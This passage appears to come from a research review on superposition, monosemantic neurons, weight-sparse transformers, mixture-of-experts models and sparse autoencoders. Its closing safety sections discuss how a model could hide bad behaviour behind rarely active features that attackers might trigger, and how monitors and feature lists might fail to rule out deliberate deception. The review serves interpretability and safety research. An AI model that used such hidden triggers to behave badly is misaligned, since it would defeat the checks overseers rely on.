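Without a limit on active neurons, the score rose as the layer grew, but only by 0.10 for 32 times as many neurons. Each interval overlaps with the next, and the experiment used one training run per model, so even the upward trend needs confirmation. Letting only the eight strongest neurons fire on each token raised the score by another 0.20 at the same neuron count.

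The score is also lenient because the test favours examples that activate a neuron strongly, so a neuron with one main feature and several weaker ones could score well. Since the score is an average over neurons, it doesn't measure how many of the model's features have their own neurons. Within these limits, the result agrees with the toy networks, where extra neurons helped most when something in training also encouraged neurons to specialise.

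Other experiments support the importance of sparse activity. Yang and colleagues found that limiting the number of active neurons usually improved the chess scores and helped more in larger models, although the strictest limits were not always best. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares ordinary language models with mixture-of-experts models, which divide a layer into separate groups of neurons and use only a few groups for each token. Neurons in the mixture-of-experts models were less polysemantic. The paper links this difference to the sparse choice of groups, so the comparison does not test neuron count alone.

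Korznikov and colleagues also tried reducing the number of neurons while keeping the task the same. They took one layer of the sparse model, with 8,192 mostly interpretable neurons, and trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce its outputs. The copy was fairly accurate, with an error of about 8% of the size of the target. Each original neuron was associated mainly with about 20 neurons in the copy, and each neuron in the copy with about 150 originals. One neuron in the copy responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", each of which had activated a different neuron in the original layer. Original neurons that were often active together tended to share neurons in the copy.

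This is the clearest demonstration in a language model that a layer with fewer neurons can do nearly the same computation by mixing features. But the smaller layer also had no limit on how many neurons could fire at once, and removing that limit affected the interpretability scores more than changing the neuron count did. Training an ordinary copy with all 8,192 neurons would show how much of the mixing comes from having fewer neurons.

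## What monosemanticity costs in parameters

Giving every feature its own neuron takes few parameters in a toy network with 512 features. A language model may represent tens of millions of features, and each neuron adds thousands of weights. The number of parameters needed for monosemantic neurons depends on how many features there are and how the network connects its neurons.

### One neuron per feature

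If a residual stream has $m$ = 4,096 dimensions, each neuron in a hidden layer reads from it through 4,096 weights and writes back through another 4,096, so a layer of $k$ neurons has $2mk$ weights, ignoring biases. A layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which here means 16,384 neurons and about 134 million weights.

Now suppose that the model has 34 million features, as many as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had latents. One neuron for each would take

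$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 34{,}000{,}000 \approx 280 \text{ billion}$$

weights, about 2,000 times as many as the usual layer. An ordinary model of this width with 32 layers has about 6.4 billion weights outside its token embeddings, so this one layer would be more than 40 times the size of the whole model.

The feature count is the most doubtful assumption. Only about 12 million latents in that dictionary ever fired, and a layer with one neuron for each would need 98 billion weights. If the model has a billion features, the layer would need 8.2 trillion.

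A feature may also need more than one neuron. In the absolute-value task that Elhage and colleagues studied, a network without superposition needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. Features can also land on the same neuron by chance. If this happens as often as in the toy model of such collisions, a network with ten neurons per feature would need 2.8 trillion weights, and about 5% of features would still share a neuron.

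However, a layer needs neurons only for the features it computes, since features from earlier layers can pass through in the residual stream. The whole network needs 280 billion weights if it computes each feature only once, and 8.9 trillion if each of 32 layers needs its own 34 million neurons.

The estimate also still leaves the residual stream with about 8,300 features per dimension. This may be tolerable, since Guo and colleagues' formula gives a critical width of only about 3,500 dimensions for 34 million equally frequent features with 300 active at once. Giving each feature its own dimension in the stream would take far more parameters, because the number of weights in a layer grows as the square of the width. A single transformer layer with 34 million dimensions would have about 14 quadrillion weights.

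Most of the 280 billion weights would contribute nothing to the output on a given token. If 300 features are active, their neurons have only 2.5 million weights in total, about 2% of the weights in the usual layer. But an ordinary layer has to compute every neuron's input to find out which neurons are active, and that step alone uses half of the 280 billion weights. A design that used less compute would have to avoid computing most of these inputs.

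### What each view advises

A neuron needs 8,192 weights whether its feature is active on every tenth token or once in a billion. On the capacity view, the total number of weights needed is therefore large but finite. If there are 34 million features in all, 280 billion weights could give each one a neuron, and a developer could decide whether that is worth the money.

On the long-tail view, no network is wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. The table shows the share of feature activity that comes from features without their own neuron. It uses the earlier formula for an endless power-law list and assumes that the most frequent features get neurons first.

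| Neurons | Weights in the layer | $\alpha$ = 1.1 | $\alpha$ = 1.2 | $\alpha$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 134 million | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 34 million | 280 billion | 17% | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 8.2 trillion | 12% | 1.4% | 0.002% |

At $\alpha$ = 1.2, halving the remainder takes 32 times as many neurons, so going from 134 million weights to 280 billion reduces it by a factor of less than five. If 300 features are active on a token, a remainder of 2.8% leaves about eight of them without a neuron of their own. With a lighter tail, the same increase in weights would cover almost all activity, though infinitely many features would remain uncovered.

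If interference is the main harm, a developer needs far fewer extra parameters. Doubling the width of the 32-layer model to 8,192 dimensions adds about 19 billion weights. If no more features are active at once, this roughly halves the variance of the interference on a typical feature. Readings from probes and sparse autoencoders would then be less noisy, although most neurons might remain polysemantic.

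### The case for more superposition

By contrast, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes that training should encourage superposition, so that smaller models can match larger ones. Its main evidence is that its strongly superposed toy networks had lower loss. It also argues that adding width has become an inefficient way to lower loss, and notes that open models between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth.

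nGPT, an architecture that keeps hidden states and the rows of weight matrices at length 1, trains faster and performs better than a standard transformer. The paper compares this constraint to the rule that produced strong superposition in its toy networks, and suggests that some training methods without weight decay may do well because they allow more superposition.

This reading of nGPT's results is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Keeping vectors at a fixed length could speed up training for other reasons, and the researchers did not train language models with different amounts of superposition and compare their losses. They also caution that two models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in other ways, such as how well they reason or respond to reinforcement learning.

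If the advice is right, a developer who wants monosemanticity has to add weights and also give up the capability those weights would have provided if the network had packed more features into them.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with superposition. Developers can train a network without it, train an ordinary network and find the feature directions afterwards, or reduce superposition in training and decode what remains. They think all three are possible if the network doesn't have to compete with ordinary ones, but look very difficult for modern language models.

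A toy network can easily be trained without superposition by adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its hidden activations, although this raises the loss. The penalty in effect removes features whose importance is below a threshold. In a model with a long tail of rare features, it would prevent superposition by discarding many of the rare features that a wider network was supposed to represent.

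The researchers doubt that such a model could compete because so many features in language are rare. They give themselves as an example, since language models contain information about some of them even though their names probably occur far less than once in a million tokens. If superposition lets a model store many such features, the model behaves like a much larger one.

One argument for the combined approach doesn't depend on the architecture. If training has found the amount of superposition with the lowest loss, developers should be able to remove a little superposition with almost no increase in loss, because the loss is nearly flat near its minimum. But the increase there usually grows as the square of the change, so removing 10% would raise the loss about a hundred times as much as removing 1%. The argument does not show how much superposition a developer could remove before the loss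 became unacceptable.

Elhage and colleagues also question whether the number of neurons is the right quantity to minimise, because the real constraint is computation. A network that computed only its active neurons could replace each polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones while using little extra computation. Developers could approximate this by removing most connections between neurons, or by using only part of the network on each token.

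### Removing most of the weights

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* tries a simple way to reduce the computation wide layers need, which is to remove connections at random before training. Removing even a modest share of them raised the loss so much that an ordinary dense layer did better with the same computation. But random removal is a severe handicap, because the network cannot keep the connections that turn out to be useful.

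In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used training to determine which connections to keep. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be non-zero. Because they set the number of non-zero weights directly, they could widen a model without increasing that number.

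They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and channels that performed well enough with everything else fixed at its average activation. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in these circuits.

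At the same loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

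Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits but higher loss. Widening the models without adding layers or non-zero weights lowered loss and made circuits smaller. Each neuron or channel in a wider model then has fewer connections on average, and training has more freedom in placing them. These results are good evidence that width can make a language model easier to interpret if the number of connections does not grow with it. But circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, and small circuits don't require every neuron to be monosemantic.

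The connection counts suggest how much sparsity could reduce the number of non-zero weights. In the string-closing circuit, two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, or about 10 each. At that rate, 34 million neurons would need 340 million non-zero weights, two and a half times as many as the usual dense layer. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 connections, and the same calculation gives 1.6 billion non-zero weights. Both estimates are speculative, because the researchers picked these circuits for their apparent simplicity, and neurons in a more capable model might need many more connections.

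Using fewer non-zero weights has not yet reduced computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units built for solid blocks of numbers, and these units are inefficient when the non-zero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

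Part of the inefficiency may be avoidable, since many neurons died during training and the software was not built for sparse matrices. But the researchers think fundamental hardware limits will always keep sparse models less efficient than dense ones, and that sparse models are unlikely to match the capabilities of the best models. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

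The sparse models were not fully monosemantic either. Some of the nodes the team examined had a single meaning across all the training text, but others did not. In harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. Networks may always benefit from a little superposition, in which case widening would not remove it. Or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of dimensions, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of latents. These explanations roughly correspond to the long-tail and capacity views, and the experiments do not show which is correct.

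A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looked at single weights instead of circuits. One weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so a weight that is interpretable within one task may not be interpretable in general. The study examined two weight-sparse models, one trained on code and one on simple stories, and two dense models, Pythia-70M and one trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models were interpretable, far more than in the dense models. This strengthens the case that sparse training untangles a network, but the models were small and the result does not reduce the compute needed to train them.

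### Using part of the network at a time

Mixture-of-experts models avoid scattered connections because a small router switches whole groups of neurons, called experts, on or off for each token. The 34 million neurons in the earlier example would make about 2,075 experts of 16,384 neurons each. With one expert active per token, the layer would need about as much computation as an ordinary one, but it would still store 280 billion weights.

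Elhage and colleagues expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which can skip neurons that an input doesn't need. For example, a model need not run its neurons for German on French text, or its neurons for Harry Potter on scientific papers. Skipping neurons saves computation, as superposition does by letting rare features share them.

The router must select experts that together contain all the features active on a token. A French newspaper report on a football club's bankruptcy involves a language, a sport, a legal process and a style of writing. If each of these has its own expert, the router has to select several. If it selects fewer, common features need copies in many experts, which uses up neurons that could have represented rare features.

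In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the idea by splitting the toy model of superposition into experts. Each expert had its own matrix of feature directions, and the router chose experts using the full list of features. In one comparison, every model had 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model used all 20 dimensions together, while the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

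The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. The experts also separated features, since two features in different experts can interfere only when both experts are active. The dense model's loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower than the mixtures', though the gap narrowed with more experts. The abstract's suggestion that these models may become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance" is more optimistic than this comparison supports.

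The number of features per dimension, and with it superposition, fell largely because the mixtures stored fewer features. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, the dense model represented more features than it had dimensions, while the mixtures tended to stop at about one feature per dimension. In a language model, the dropped features would probably be rare ones. The paper's formula may also exaggerate the decline. It divides by the number of active experts, which rose from one to five across the mixtures, and this undercounts features if the active experts store different ones.

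The comparison also gave every model the same total number of dimensions, but a mixture of experts is attractive mainly because it can have many more neurons for the same computation. In a second set of experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues kept the number of active dimensions fixed and added experts, so the total grew. Features generally shared dimensions less in these mixtures than in the dense model. The mixtures also represented some features that the dense model dropped. This setup is closer to what Elhage and colleagues had in mind, but the networks had only two or three features.

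These experiments also weaken one of the original reasons to hope that a developer could eliminate superposition completely rather than just reduce it. Elhage and colleagues had inferred that this might be possible because they found sharp transitions between networks with and without superposition. In the mixtures, features instead moved gradually between sharing a dimension and having their own.

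Chaudhari and colleagues call features "monosemantic" when they do not overlap, even if they do not align with neurons. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether individual neurons become interpretable. *The Expert Strikes Back* is better evidence because it found that neurons are less polysemantic in mixture-of-experts language models.

### Paying after training

A sparse autoencoder puts the extra parameters in the tool used to analyze the model rather than in the model itself. Each latent has one vector for reading and another for writing, so it uses as many weights as a neuron. A dictionary of 34 million latents on a 4,096-dimensional stream therefore has about 280 billion weights.

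The advantage of a dictionary is that it leaves the model's capability intact, and users can run the model without it. Researchers can train a dictionary for only one layer, using far less text than the model needed. To cover every layer, though, they have to train a dictionary for each one.

A dictionary latent is also less certain than a dedicated neuron, because it estimates a direction that the model may or may not use, while the neuron is part of the model's computation. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 test by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with the same number of latents. When some directions were much rarer than others, two common types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The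 best of the other types recovered 43%.

In this test, the dictionary missed most of the rare features even though it had a latent available for every feature. The directions were independent and random, unlike those in a language model, so the percentages may not carry over. But the test shows that having enough latents does not guarantee finding the rare features, even when the number of features is finite and known.

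Larger dictionaries can also increase absorption, in which a latent for a general property fails to fire on some examples because a more specific latent fires instead. For instance, a latent for cities might not fire on Paris because Paris has its own latent. Someone who relied on the general latent would then miss the cases that the larger dictionary represents separately. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark in which increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every type of autoencoder but increased absorption for all types except one.

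Autoencoders are also better at showing what a network represents than how it computes. Gao and colleagues note that an earlier method for building circuits from autoencoder latents needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain behaviour. Their own circuits are far smaller but come from small models built for the purpose, whereas researchers can apply autoencoders to the large models people use.

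### Why rare features matter for safety

Elhage and colleagues give a reason to isolate rare features even though each has little effect on a model's average loss. They want to be able to say with confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Tests can show that a model did not deceive anyone in the cases they covered, but a claim about all cases requires some way to account for everything the model could do.

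They suggest that a complete list of features could provide this. For a model that understands the world, the list would include features for deception, because the model needs them to read a novel or recognise a fraud. The claim would therefore have to be subtler than the absence of such features, for example that none of them take part in the circuits that choose what the model does. A complete list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

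A claim about all features fails if the list it relies on omits even one relevant feature. If there are 34 million features, a list that is 99.9% complete still omits 34,000. Knowing how much of the network's activity the list accounts for does not help much, because the features behind the last 1% of activity can outnumber all the others.

The missing features would also be mostly rare ones, because both neurons and dictionaries tend to cover frequent features first. A feature's frequency in the training data is a poor guide to how much it matters. A model that behaves badly only in unusual circumstances might detect those circumstances with a feature that is almost never active in ordinary text. Such a feature could become common once people use the model in new ways, or an attacker could trigger it on purpose.

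Superposition makes it hard to know when the list of features is complete, because removing one feature's direction from the activations also removes part of any features that overlap with it. What remains does not reliably show which features are still to be found. If features did not overlap, researchers could find and remove directions one at a time until nothing was left.

Someone would still have to label a complete set of clean neurons. At one minute per neuron, labelling 34 million of them would take one person about 65 years without a break. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. Any claim based on a full list would therefore depend on the accuracy of automated labels.

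### What partial coverage supports

Many useful claims do not need a complete list of a model's features. Researchers can check whether a model represents a particular property by training a probe, which needs only 4,096 weights in this example. Shi and colleagues report that in a model trained on chess games, linear probes scored 0.98 at detecting properties of the board, while the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48. A probe needs fewer parameters and is more reliable when researchers can name and label the property in advance, but it cannot help them find properties they haven't thought to look for.

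Understanding one circuit can also reveal a fault without understanding the rest of the network. The bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model and dense models of similar capability all made this mistake.

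They propose applying the same approach to large models on a narrow range of inputs. In preliminary work, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and carried that change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. The effect was weaker in a second task. They suggest training such a sparse model only on inputs related to deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. This could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, though it would not explain the whole large model.

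Elhage and colleagues had already objected to this kind of plan. In their toy networks, features that occurred together were often represented by directions at right angles to one another, so a network can look free of superposition on a narrow set of inputs even when it isn't overall. They argued that safety claims need explanations that hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data, and that understanding a network one narrow region at a time is unlikely to provide them.

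The objection defeats the claim that a model never deceives, but not more limited claims. A developer could use partial coverage to argue that a known mechanism drives refusals on a specified set of requests, or that a monitor detects a particular form of deception at a measured rate. The strength of such claims depends on the inputs behind them and on how strictly researchers test the circuit. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. In early experiments, it was much harder to get the circuits to pass a stricter test that replaced those activations with values from other inputs.
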